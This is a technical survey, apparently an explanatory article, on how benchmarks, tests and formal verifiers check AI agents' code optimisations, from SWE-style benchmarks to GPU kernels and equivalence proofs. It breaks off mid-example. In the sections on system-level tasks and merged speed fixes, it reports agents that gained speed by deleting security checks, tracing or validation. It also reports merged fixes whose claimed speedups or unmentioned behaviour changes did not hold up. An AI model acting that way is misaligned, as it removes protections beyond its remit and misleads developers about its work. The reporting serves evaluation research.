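*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses model-written performance tests for 102 tasks from ten projects. Each test times a realistic job and checks that the output is correct. The agent sees one of the tests, and the benchmark grades its patch on all of them. A patch succeeds if every output is correct and the patched code reaches at least 95% of the speed of the developers' version.

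The same tests check speed and output, so a patch can't succeed by quickly returning a wrong answer on the timed job, as long as the test checks the relevant part of the output. But these tests cover only the jobs the model generated. The project's ordinary tests, which include unusual inputs and calls from other code, do not count.

SWE-Perf, which has 140 tasks, also uses the same tests to check correctness and measure speed, but they are ordinary unit tests taken from the projects, and they check behaviour that the developers cared about. However, developers usually keep unit tests short, which makes them poorly suited to measuring speed.

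Shetty and colleagues describe some failed GSO attempts on the project's website. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code to process eight pixels of an image at once, but the code accessed memory unsafely at the edges of the image and crashed. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to speed up `ufunc.at`, a NumPy operation that updates selected elements of an array. It added a fast path for addition and subtraction on one-dimensional arrays and used the original function for everything else. Shetty and colleagues attribute this failure to working in Python when the slow code was in a lower layer. In the simplified code they show, the fast path also returns a new array instead of changing the existing one, so it doesn't do the same thing as the original function even on the inputs it was written for.

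### The July 2026 audit

Timing results depend on the machine, so a benchmark may treat a change as an improvement when it helps only on some computers. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the reference patches (the developers' changes) for all three benchmarks. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

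| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Correctness check | Outputs of generated performance tests | The project's unit tests | The project's unit tests |
| Timing job | The same generated tests | The same unit tests | A separate script |
| Reference faster than the original in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Reference meets the benchmark's own standard in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |

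The benchmarks set different standards. GSO, for example, generally requires each test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, while SWE-fficiency requires a gain larger than twice the normal variation between runs. A patch fails if it misses the standard in even one of 12 runs, so a patch that fails may still be useful.

The median reference patch in SWE-Perf changed the running time by only 0.03%, while repeated measurements of the same patch typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. On such a task, chance could decide whether an agent appears to have made the code faster.

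Chen and colleagues then took the 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency that met the standard in every run and looked at ten public submissions, each from an agent with a different model. On 384 of them (85%), at least one submission matched or beat the reference patch. Every task had at least one patch that passed the tests, and all but one task had a patch that was both correct and faster than the original code.

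This figure describes the best of ten attempts, so it says little about whether a particular agent will succeed. Suppose each of ten agents solves a task with a probability of only 20%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Almost nine tasks in ten would then have a solution from at least one agent, although each agent would fail on four out of five. Real agents' results are not independent, because they succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, but together they still solve more than any one of them does alone. Claude Opus 4.6, the best individual agent, solved 41% of all GSO tasks.

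Chen and colleagues chose the best of ten patches after the benchmark had checked them all. A developer without those checks would have to work out which patches were correct. Each of the 66 tasks where no agent matched the reference had at least one correct patch, but 160 of the 660 attempts at those tasks (24%) failed the correctness checks.

The newest models in the audit were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded. Opus 4.6 beat the developers on 258 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, compared with 212 for Claude 4.5 Opus, but had a lower overall score (0.155 against 0.225). This can happen because the overall score is a harmonic mean, in which a few very low ratios can outweigh dozens of wins. The audit doesn't give what share of Opus 4.6's patches broke tests, so it can't show whether regressions became rarer.

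### Correct changes that save no time

Many online services consist of separate programs that call one another over a network. A slow response may come from any of them, or from the way they interact. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (October 2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues created 65 tasks by adding known performance problems to seven such systems. They tested three agents with three models each, running every combination three times per task, for a total of 1,755 runs.

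The score is the share of the added delay that the agent removed. A run scored zero if it removed no delay, failed a functional test, or gained speed by disabling something the system needed, such as security checks or logging. In 48.7% of the 982 runs that scored zero, the agent's changes were correct and followed the rules but made the system no faster. The best combination of agent and model removed 42% of the delay on average.

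In one task, a lock allowed only one request at a time to read five values from a cache. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote, "The 5 individual gets are cheap". That would be true for a single request, but with many users each request had to queue for the lock. The agent kept the lock and combined seven other network calls into one. Its changes passed the functional tests, but the average response still took almost six seconds.

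Measuring the running system may help. Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max scored 47.7 when it had a tool for load testing and tracing requests, compared with an average of 39.4 without it. The researchers ran the test with the tool only once per task, and scores fell on two of the seven systems.

A correct change that saves no time isn't a regression, but developers take on new code, with whatever faults the tests missed, for no benefit. Other runs scored zero because the agent removed useful behaviour. Qwen and DeepSeek more often broke the rules, for example by deleting request tracing or validation, which makes a system faster by making it do less.

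### Adding optimisations to a compiler

A mistake in a compiler's optimiser can break any program the compiler translates. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, gave agents 19 tasks from the LLVM compiler project. Each task was to implement a *peephole optimisation*, a rule that replaces a few instructions with faster ones. For example, `(4 >> x) & 1` shifts the binary number 100 to the right by `x` places and keeps the last digit. The result is 1 only if `x` is 2, so the compiler can use `x == 2` instead.

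The agent sees one or two examples and must write a general rule, including the conditions under which it holds. To check these conditions, Xu and colleagues generated up to 1,000 variants of each task's test programs. They used Alive2, which can prove that an optimised program is a valid replacement for the original, and a second tool that estimates running time. A patch was *behaviourally valid* if none of its outputs was wrong or slower than the unoptimised code.

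| Model | Runs that built | Runs that were behaviourally valid | Tasks with a wrong transformation in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 68% | 0 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 63% | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98% | 54% | 7 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 47% | 4 of 19 |

Nearly every patch built, but between a third and a half were invalid. Not all of these were functional regressions, because "valid" covers speed as well as correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no wrong transformation in any task, so its invalid patches either made some programs slower or stopped the compiler from finishing. One bad result among hundreds of variants is enough to make a patch invalid. In a separate comparison of individual variants, between 97.0% and 98.5% of the models' outputs were valid, compared with 98.4% for the LLVM developers' changes. Almost all of the developers' failures were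 slower code, and none was a wrong transformation.

Some wrong transformations omitted a necessary condition. For instance, a compiler may replace an unsigned comparison with a signed one if both numbers have the same sign. Without that condition, the replacement can change the result. With 8-bit numbers, −1 < 1 is true in a signed comparison but false in an unsigned one, because the bits for −1 then represent 255.

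Other patches made the compiler run forever. A new rule rewrote an expression into a second form, and an existing rule changed it back, so the compiler kept switching between the two even though each rule preserved the meaning of the program being compiled.

### Speed fixes that developers accepted

Reviewers can catch some of these problems before a change is *merged*, or accepted into a project. Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. They measured each fix at three workload sizes and generated tests to compare the program before and after the change.

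Eighteen of the fixes delivered the speedup the agent had claimed. Three made the code faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. In 24 fixes, the new code's output differed from the original's. The difference was intended or harmless in ten of these. The other 14 changed the program's behaviour in a way the fix's description did not mention, and ten of those 14 failed or gave a different result on input the function was meant to handle.

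Several of the faults came from conditional optimisations:

- In java-util, a Java library, the agent replaced a linear search through a map's keys with a binary search. The new version could miss a key if the user had inserted the keys in descending order. The project later fixed this.
- A rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.
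- The numbagg library switched to a formula for covariance that needs only one pass over the data. It loses precision when the numbers are large compared with their spread, and its relative error reached 13%.
- A store for game-like objects worked until the program added a 32nd type of component, then threw an exception.

None of these inputs appeared in the tests that came with the fixes, and only ten of the 30 fixes had tests that ran every changed line affecting performance. The tests were also weak evidence of a speed gain, because for 17 of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, the tests passed there too.

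The java-util change also shows why input size matters when timing code. With the four keys in the fix's own test, the binary search was 9% slower than the code it replaced, but with 600 keys it was 4.8 times as fast.

The 14 cases make up nearly half of a selected sample, so the share of all merged speed fixes that break something could be different. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that changed a test file and that they could build and measure without a network, a database or special hardware. The agents had submitted these fixes by October 2025, so newer models may do better. The researchers' generated tests could also have missed other differences.

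Developers rejected 480 of the 1,105 fixes they had decided on, but seldom because they had measured the result. Only 3% of the discussions of rejected fixes included a request for a measurement, and 61% contained no reason for the rejection. One rejected change to the scheduling software Cal.com was supposed to speed up time-zone calculations. When Qi and colleagues ran it, it was 25% slower and returned only half the available time slots for one time zone.

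## Why are errors in optimised GPU code hard to see?

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computing for AI models, and programmers increasingly ask language models to speed up GPU code. Checking the result is difficult because even a correct optimisation usually changes the last digits of the output. Tests therefore have to accept small differences, and a fault can hide among them. Other faults appear only for certain input sizes, or when thousands of parallel threads run in a particular order.

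A *GPU kernel* is a function that a GPU runs in many *threads* at once, usually with each thread handling its own part of the data. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) points out that AI models rely on a few dozen operations, and that programmers keep rewriting the kernels for these operations to support new chips and number formats. Each rewrite should compute the same function as the kernel it replaces.

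### Threads that interfere with one another

A *data race* occurs when two threads use the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, illustrate this with softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. In outline, each thread runs this code:

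```c
buf[tid] = expf(x[tid]);    // store one exponential
__syncthreads();            // wait for the other threads
float sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < N; i++)
    sum += buf[i];          // read every thread's value
y[tid] = buf[tid] / sum;
```

Here `tid` is the thread's number, and `__syncthreads` is a *barrier*, which makes each thread in a group wait until all of them have reached it. If a model deletes the barrier to make the kernel faster, the kernel still compiles, but thread 0 may add up the values before thread 1 has stored its own. For the input `[0, 0]`, both results should be 0.5, but if `buf[1]` still holds 0 when thread 0 reads it, thread 0 returns 1.

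A kernel with a data race can pass every test if its threads happen to run in a harmless order. Tools that check a kernel as it runs can miss the race for the same reason. Vu and Tan found four data races in published libraries, and NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer reported none of them when they ran it.

### Why tests can't require equal results

Floating-point addition is not associative, so regrouping a sum can change its result, as it did with 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3. The difference can be much larger than a change in the last digit. In double precision, (1e20 − 1e20) + 1 gives 1, while 1e20 + (−1e20 + 1) gives 0. These numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to −1e20 leaves it unchanged.

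A simple loop adds numbers from first to last. A fast kernel gives each thread part of the list and then combines the partial sums, which changes how the additions are grouped. Driscoll and colleagues note that the output of an optimised kernel almost never matches the original's bit for bit.

Tests usually accept a result *a* if it is close enough to the reference result *b*:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|.

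The *absolute tolerance*, atol, allows a fixed error, and the *relative tolerance*, rtol, allows an error proportional to the size of the reference value. Suppose both are 0.001. If the reference value is 1,000, the test accepts an error of about 1. If the reference value is 0.002, the test accepts an error of about 0.001, which is half the reference value.

Vu and Tan found a fault of this kind in FlagGems, a library of GPU kernels. One of its kernels computes a variance from 1/√(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Squaring and inverting this gives variance + ε, so the kernel should subtract ε. It adds ε instead, so the result is too large by 2ε. If ε is 0.00001, the error is 0.00002, well within a tolerance of 0.001. The error is negligible for a variance near 1 but serious for a variance near 0.00001. Vu and Tan warn that the error could also build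 up over millions of training steps.

### Tests with one size or a narrow range of values

Many kernels process data in fixed-size pieces and pad the last piece if it is too short. Suppose a softmax kernel works on four numbers at a time and receives a row of three zeros. Each result should be 1/3. The kernel has to fill the fourth place with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, so that it adds nothing to the sum. If the kernel fills it with 0, whose exponential is 1, each result becomes 1/4. A row of four numbers needs no padding, so a test that uses only such rows won't detect the error.

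A narrow range of test inputs can also hide an error. *Leaky ReLU* leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, often 0.01. A kernel that uses 0.1 by mistake turns −1 into −0.1 instead of −0.01, but it passes any test whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1.

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted faults, including these two, in nine of 24 kernels and left the other 15 correct. The faults were modelled on mistakes that language models are known to make. All nine faulty kernels passed a check that, like those in kernel benchmarks, compares outputs at one fixed size.

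Sarkar then generated more varied tests. For each operation, an input description lists the sizes to try and specifies which sizes must match, for example so that two matrices can be multiplied. The sizes include regular ones such as 256 and awkward ones such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. The tests cover two levels of precision and compare each output with a double-precision calculation.

| Operation | Planted fault | Failures with varied tests |
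|---|---|---|
| Softmax (two kernels) | Padding adds to the sum | 10 of 30 and 13 of 30 |
| GELU | Missing factor of 0.5 | 29 of 30 |
| SiLU | Uses 2x in place of x in one step | 29 of 30 |
| RMSNorm and L2 norm | Missing square root | 30 of 30 for each |
| Leaky ReLU | Factor of 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 30 of 30 |
| Matrix multiplication | Overwrites a running total instead of adding to it | Whenever the sum has more than one term |
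| Attention | Missing scaling factor | Whenever the vectors have 8 or more entries |

The varied tests caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The choice of sizes mattered most for softmax. One faulty softmax kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes but failed six of ten with awkward sizes. Sarkar later added a tenth faulty kernel and a sixteenth correct one, repeated the experiment on five types of GPU, and got the same verdicts on all of them.

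Sarkar planted the faults, so the results show which mistakes a fixed test can miss, but not how often models make them. The fixed test also seems unusually weak. For an input of 1, GELU should return about 0.84. Without the factor of 0.5 it returns 1.68, an error that a tolerance of 0.001 would catch at any input size. Sarkar attributes six of the nine misses to loose tolerances, so the evidence for varying the input size comes mainly from the softmax and matrix kernels.

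### KernelBench and KernelBench-Verified

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, created a widely used test of whether models can write fast GPU kernels. It has 250 tasks, each a piece of code in PyTorch, a library for building AI models. Level 1 has 100 single operations, level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and level 3 has 50 complete models. The language model has to write a faster replacement. KernelBench runs both versions on five random inputs of the same size and compares the outputs, then measures their speed. The score is

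fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch) / (all tasks).

The metric fast₀ is the share of tasks with a correct kernel, and fast₁ is the share with a kernel that is correct and faster than PyTorch.

Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 kernels with 100 inputs each to see whether five inputs were enough. The same 50 kernels passed with five inputs as with 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values did so on every input, so more inputs of this kind would add little. But all the inputs for a task are the same size, so this experiment could not reveal a padding fault.

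Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, made the test stricter. They ran each kernel on the original inputs and on three copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They kept the sizes fixed because fast kernels are often legitimately written for one size. They also made the speed comparison fairer by switching on PyTorch's faster matrix multiplication mode for recent NVIDIA chips. Seven models had five attempts at each task, and the fastest correct kernel counted.

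GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, appeared to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average under the original rules. Under the new rules it averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, so its kernels typically took about 14% longer to run. Some of the reported speedups had come from flaws in the evaluation.

The fairer baseline accounts for most of the drop. On the sequences of operations, the new baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations the extra inputs mattered more. They reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then reduced it to 0.90.

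On 14% of the tasks, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed the new ones. One faulty kernel from any of the seven models was enough for a task to count, so 14% is not the share of kernels that were wrong. GPT-5.5 still produced at least one correct kernel for 98.4% of the tasks. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier and received no feedback on their attempts, so newer coding agents may do better.

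One of GPT-5.5's faulty kernels calculated the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Like numbagg's one-pass covariance formula, this is algebraically correct but loses precision when it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. The numbers 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 have a variance of about 0.67. Their squares are around 100 million, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so the subtraction can give 0 or 8 but not 0.67. On the original inputs, the kernel's error was below 0.0001. It rose to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large and to 0.089 when they were a hundredth of the size.

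A stricter tolerance can reject correct kernels. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's success rate on single operations fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the fall to correct kernels that add long lists of numbers in a different order, which they estimate can cause errors of up to about 0.0006. The kernels that still passed were faster on average, so the stricter test also made the model look faster, raising its average speed from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's.

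Even tests on all four sets of inputs missed some faults. In one task, a table of predictions has 32,768 rows and as many columns, and each column has its own multiplier. A kernel written by Kimi K2.6 chose each entry's multiplier by its row instead of its column. The tests missed this because the output is an average over about a billion random entries, which is almost the same either way.

### What the verifiers prove

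A verifier reasons about all permitted inputs instead of sampling them. Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which uses *symbolic execution*. It runs a kernel on symbols such as x₀ and x₁ in place of numbers, so that each output is a formula, and then checks whether the old and new formulas are equal. For two inputs, the first output of softmax is

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁).

A common optimised version subtracts the larger input, M, from both exponents:

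e^(x₀−M) / (e^(x₀−M) + e^(x₁−M)).

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M gives the original formula, so the two are equal.

Volta also records what each thread reads and writes between barriers, and reports a race if two threads conflict. It has to try only one order of execution, because Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order contains no race or deadlock (threads waiting for one another forever), every other order gives the same formulas. However, Volta accepts only kernels whose sizes, memory addresses and branches it can work out in advance. It also compares the two versions one group of threads at a time, so it can't check an optimisation that moves work between groups.

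Vu and Tan's RACER takes a similar approach but follows all the groups and is designed to find bugs in existing software. In 2,408 kernels from 41 projects it helped them find 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. Several show what an ordinary comparison of outputs overlooks:

- A function that should set every number from −0.5 to 0.5 to zero leaves exactly 0.5 unchanged. Random inputs almost never hit that value.
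- A kernel adds its results to a memory cell that nobody has set to zero. The answer is right only if the cell happens to hold zero already.
- A kernel returns 64 correct numbers but writes 4,096, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

Vu and Tan judged that even a tester who tried every possible input, with the usual tolerance, would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs. In their runs, compute-sanitizer caught 18 and Volta caught 9. All 82 bugs were found with RACER, so the list leaves out any that RACER missed. The count also doesn't measure how often language models make mistakes, because the kernels were taken from published libraries regardless of who or what wrote them. RACER could not process 499 of the kernels (20.7%), and each of its proofs covers one choice of sizes.

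*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write proofs about kernels that a model had generated. For 74% of the kernels for KernelBench's single operations, it proved that no thread uses memory outside the permitted area and that no data races occur. It proved equivalence to the PyTorch code for only 14%, all of which process each number separately. The safety proofs don't cover the values a kernel computes, so a leaky ReLU kernel with the wrong factor could still pass.

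Some of the races that such proofs rule out would do little harm. Chatterjee and colleagues show a kernel by GPT-4.1 that passed its tests even though several threads can write to the same memory location. In the printed code, this happens only if each group has one or two threads, far fewer than usual, and even then the threads all write the same value.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) also uses language models to write proofs, which the proof-checking language Lean then verifies. People check a model of the GPU's operations once, in advance, and don't have to trust the agent's work on individual kernels. *LARK* reports proofs for nine of ten kernels taken at random from popular software for running AI models. The tenth had a previously unreported data race. The proofs cover equivalence and races but don't rule out writes beyond the memory the surrounding program has set aside.

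Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, combine Lean with VerCors, the verifier that ProofWright uses for memory safety and races. Unlike the other four projects, they prove equivalence for single-precision numbers. On 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five valid attempts each, Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with an equivalence proof for all 30 and with both an equivalence proof and a VerCors proof for 22. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 18 and 11. The Lean proof is about a version of the kernel that runs one step at a time, so it applies to the actual kernel only if the translation is correct and the separate proof that there are no races holds.

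| Tool | What a successful proof establishes | Numbers in the equivalence proof |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | Equivalence, no races or deadlocks | Real |
| RACER | Equivalence for one choice of sizes | Real |
| ProofWright | Memory safety and no races, sometimes equivalence | Integer or real |
| LARK | Equivalence and no races | Real |
| Browne and colleagues | Equivalence, memory safety and no races | Single precision |

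### Real numbers or floating-point numbers?

Proofs over real numbers ignore rounding and overflow, so a kernel can be proved correct and still fail on an actual GPU. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, an agent proves that max(0, x) and (x + |x|)/2, two ways of replacing negative numbers with zero, are equivalent. The proof is for integers, and the same algebra holds for real numbers. But the largest finite single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If x is 2 × 10³⁸, x + |x| exceeds that limit and the second formula returns infinity.

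Few programs use numbers that large, but softmax reaches the same limit with much smaller inputs, because e¹⁰⁰ is too large for single precision. Given `[100, 100]`, the simple version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). The version that subtracts the largest input returns the right answer, 0.5 for each. Volta proves the two equivalent. That is useful when a programmer replaces the simple version with the better one, but by the same proof Volta would also accept an edit that removed the subtraction to save time.

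Browne and colleagues' checker catches differences that a proof over real numbers would miss. Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which compares as equal to zero but gives minus infinity when a program divides 1 by it. The checker rejected one kernel by Claude Opus 5 for leaving negative zero unchanged where PyTorch returns ordinary zero, though this would affect hardly any program. A softmax kernel by GPT-5.6 Terra had a more worrying fault. It found the largest input with a function that ignores NaN, whereas the reference passes NaN on. NaN often indicates that an earlier calculation has gone wrong, so ignoring it can hide the problem.

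This strictness means that a proof can't rely on algebra that fails under rounding. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that both versions call, so their method can't use the rule eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ, which makes the two versions of softmax equal. For matrix multiplication, the order of the additions is part of the specification. A kernel that divides a sum among several threads would therefore fail, even though combining partial sums is often more accurate than adding the numbers one at a time. Browne and colleagues did not try to produce fast kernels, so their 30 equivalence proofs don't show that the method works for heavily optimised code.

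*LARK* leaves rounding to ordinary tests, which suits the faults described here. The wrong sign in FlagGems is an algebra error, so RACER finds it however small its effect. GPT-5.5's variance formula is algebraically correct, so a proof over real numbers would accept it, and the rounding error showed up only with inputs of a different size. Tests run after such a proof can focus on inputs likely to cause severe rounding errors, such as very large or nearly equal numbers.

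## Can two versions of a program be proved equivalent?

Many pairs of programs can be proved equivalent, but no method works for every pair. The usual approach turns both versions into formulas and has a solver search for an input on which they differ. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the proof covers every input in the domain, which no number of tests can do. The proof still depends on which property someone chose to prove and on a mathematical model of the language and the machine.

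### Searching for a difference

*Symbolic execution*, the method Volta applies to GPU kernels, runs a program on symbols in place of values. If a model replaces `x * 2` with `x + x`, the two formulas look obviously equal. But computers usually store integers in a fixed number of bits. An unsigned 8-bit integer holds values from 0 to 255 and wraps around after that, so 200 + 200 gives 144. The check has to use the same arithmetic:

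Is there an x from 0 to 255 for which (x × 2) mod 256 ≠ (x + x) mod 256?

An *SMT solver* is a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. To check whether 2x and x + x are equal, it can treat x as eight unknown bits and look for a value that satisfies the formula 2x ≠ x + x. Doubling x moves every bit one place to the left and puts a 0 at the end. Adding x to itself does the same, because each column contains two equal bits, which leave 0 in their own column and carry that bit to the next one. No x satisfies the formula, which proves the two expressions equal. The same argument works for 64 bits, where trying every value would take centuries.

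Now suppose a model simplifies `x * 2 / 2` to `x`. This time the solver finds a difference at x = 128. Doubling 128 gives 256, which wraps around to 0, so the original returns 0 and the edited version returns 128. Anyone can confirm this by running both versions.

For code with branches, symbolic execution records the condition for reaching each result. The function `shipping` charges a non-member 9 if `weight > 10` and 5 otherwise. The faulty edit changes the condition to `weight >= 10`. The outputs differ only when exactly one of these conditions holds, so the solver returns a weight of 10, which neither of the function's two tests uses.

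Twenty independent `if` statements give more than a million possible paths through a program, though many tools merge paths to avoid listing them all. A loop can create unlimited paths, because each number of repetitions is a separate path.

*Bounded checking* deals with loops by setting a limit. The checker copies the body of the loop a fixed number of times, called *unrolling*, and ignores any run that needs more. Suppose an edit to a function that adds up a list makes it stop after 100 items:

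```python
# before
for x in xs:
    total += x
# after
for x in xs[:100]:
    total += x
```

A checker that unrolls both loops 64 times accepts this edit. It covers every possible combination of values in lists of up to 64 items, far more than any test suite could, but the fault first appears with the 101st item. Unrolling the loops 128 times would reveal the fault but produce a larger formula.

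### Translation validation and Alive2

Leroy proved a whole compiler correct, which meant proving that it handles every program properly. *Translation validation* instead checks one result at a time. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the idea in *Translation Validation* (1998), and Necula applied it in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000). The check doesn't depend on how the new code was produced, so the method suits code from a language model as well as from a compiler.

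Alive2, the tool that tested agents' new compiler rules, is a translation validator for LLVM. Like many compilers, LLVM first translates a program into an intermediate language and optimises it there. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool compares a function in this language before and after an optimisation. It checks *refinement*, Leroy's requirement that the new code do only what the old code could have done. *Alive2 Part 1* (Lopes and Regehr) explains that compilers often change the meaning of code in permitted ways, which a strict equivalence test would reject.

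In LLVM, even `x + x` and `x * 2` are not equivalent, because x can be *undefined*, for example when the program reads memory that it never set. An undefined value may be a different number each time the program uses it. `x * 2` uses x once, so the result is always even, but `x + x` uses it twice, and the two uses could give 3 and 4, which add up to 7. Replacing `x + x` with `x * 2` is a valid refinement because it only removes possible results, while the reverse replacement is invalid because it adds odd results.

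Alive2 turns the definition of refinement into a formula, negates it and uses a solver to search for a case that satisfies the negation. It splits the problem into smaller queries, which are easier to solve and give clearer error messages. One query checks whether the new function can perform an undefined operation where the old one would not. Another checks whether the two can return different values when the old value is well defined.

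The tool unrolls each loop a limited number of times, so it misses any fault that needs more repetitions to appear. Lopes and colleagues recommend a limit of at least two for optimisations that leave the loop's structure alone. Some optimisations need a limit of 64, because one repetition of the new loop may do the work of 32 in the old one, and the check should cover two repetitions of the new loop.

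Pointers add to the computation needed. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, explains that a checker with no other information must assume that each memory access could touch any object in use, which leaves the solver with many cases to consider.

Despite these limits, Lopes and colleagues found 47 new bugs by running Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, and the compiler's developers had fixed 28 of them by the time of the paper. The 2021 version could not process every function. It skipped those that used function pointers, for example, and it modelled only 54 of LLVM's 258 standard built-in operations outside its core instructions.

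### Relating two loops without a bound

A proof about a loop can cover any number of repetitions if it finds a relation between the two programs that holds every time they reach the top of the loop. Here the new version replaces a multiplication with a running value:

```python
# old
i = 0; total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + 2 * i
    i = i + 1

# new
i = 0; total = 0; step = 0
while i < n:
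    total = total + step
    step = step + 2
    i = i + 1
```

Write i₁ for the old program's `i` and i₂ for the new program's. The relation is

i₁ = i₂, total₁ = total₂ and step₂ = 2 × i₁.

This is a *relational invariant*. It holds at the start because every variable in it is 0. If it holds before a repetition, it also holds afterwards. Both programs add the same amount to `total` because step₂ equals 2 × i₁. Then i₁ goes up by 1 and step₂ goes up by 2, so step₂ is still twice i₁. Both loops stop at the same time because i₁ = i₂ and `n` is the same, so the final totals are equal for every `n`.

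The relation "`i` and `total` always agree" is true but too weak for the proof. It allows a state, which the programs never reach, where both `i` are 3, both totals are 6 and `step` is 100. From that state, the totals would differ after the next repetition. Most of the difficulty in these proofs is finding a relation strong enough that if it holds before a repetition, it also holds afterward.

*Relational Hoare logic*, which Benton set out in *Simple relational correctness proofs for static analyses and program transformations* (2004), has rules for building such proofs. Its basic statement is

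C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′.

This means that if programs C and D start in states related by Φ, either both run forever or both finish in states related by Φ′. For equivalence, Φ requires equal inputs and Φ′ requires equal outputs. A proof can split each program into parts, relate the parts and join the results, as long as the relation after one pair of parts implies the relation that the next pair needs.

Other researchers reused existing tools. In *Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (2011), Barthe, Crespo and Kunz merge the two programs into one so that a tool for checking single programs can compare them. Godlin and Strichman's *Regression Verification* (2009) deals with successive versions of the same program and uses their similarities.

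### Can models write these proofs?

A language model can propose the relation, and a checker can then test it. Wang and colleagues examined how well this works in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026), giving five models 100 pairs of short programs in each of two artificial languages. One language replaces signs such as `+` and `<` with unfamiliar symbols. The other also reverses conditions, so a loop repeats while its condition is false.

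In one task, the model judged whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent and explained its answer in ordinary language. In another, it wrote a proof in relational Hoare logic, which a separate program checked using the solver cvc5. The model could leave some claims unproved for cvc5 to try to confirm.

Every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs in each language, but the share of first proofs the checker accepted ranged from 36% to 94%. The table combines the results for the two languages. For the accepted first proofs, the last column shows how much of the programs' code was covered only by claims left to the solver.

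| Model | Right verdict | Proof accepted, no feedback | Proof accepted, with feedback | Code left to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | Over 97% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | About half | 94% |

All 200 pairs were equivalent because the researchers kept only pairs that their checker had confirmed. The verdicts therefore don't show whether any of the models would notice a regression.

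With feedback, a model could expand its unproved claims and revise the whole proof up to twice after seeing which steps had failed. This raised overall acceptance from 56.4% to 80%. Some of the gain came from fixing the format. Of Claude Opus 5.5's 200 first responses, 58 were malformed, while each kind of invalid step appeared in at most seven.

Some accepted proofs also contained little reasoning by the model. Of GPT-6 Luna's 81 accepted first proofs, 38 derived nothing and left every statement for the solver, cvc5, to check. The solver unrolled loops only up to a limit and used fixed-width numbers, although the languages have unlimited integers, so a proof that leaves a loop to the solver is only as strong as a bounded check.

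One pair of programs draws part of the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical picture. For each pixel, the program repeats a formula until a value grows too large or the program reaches a maximum number of repetitions, and then adds the number of repetitions to a total. Both versions must reset the value between pixels, but they do it at different points. In outline:

```python
# old
x = 0
while pixels_remain():          # point H
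    x = repeat_formula(x)
    move_to_next_pixel()
    if pixels_remain():
        x = 0

# new
x = 0; first = True
while pixels_remain():          # point H
    if not first:
        x = 0
    x = repeat_formula(x)
    move_to_next_pixel()
    first = False
```

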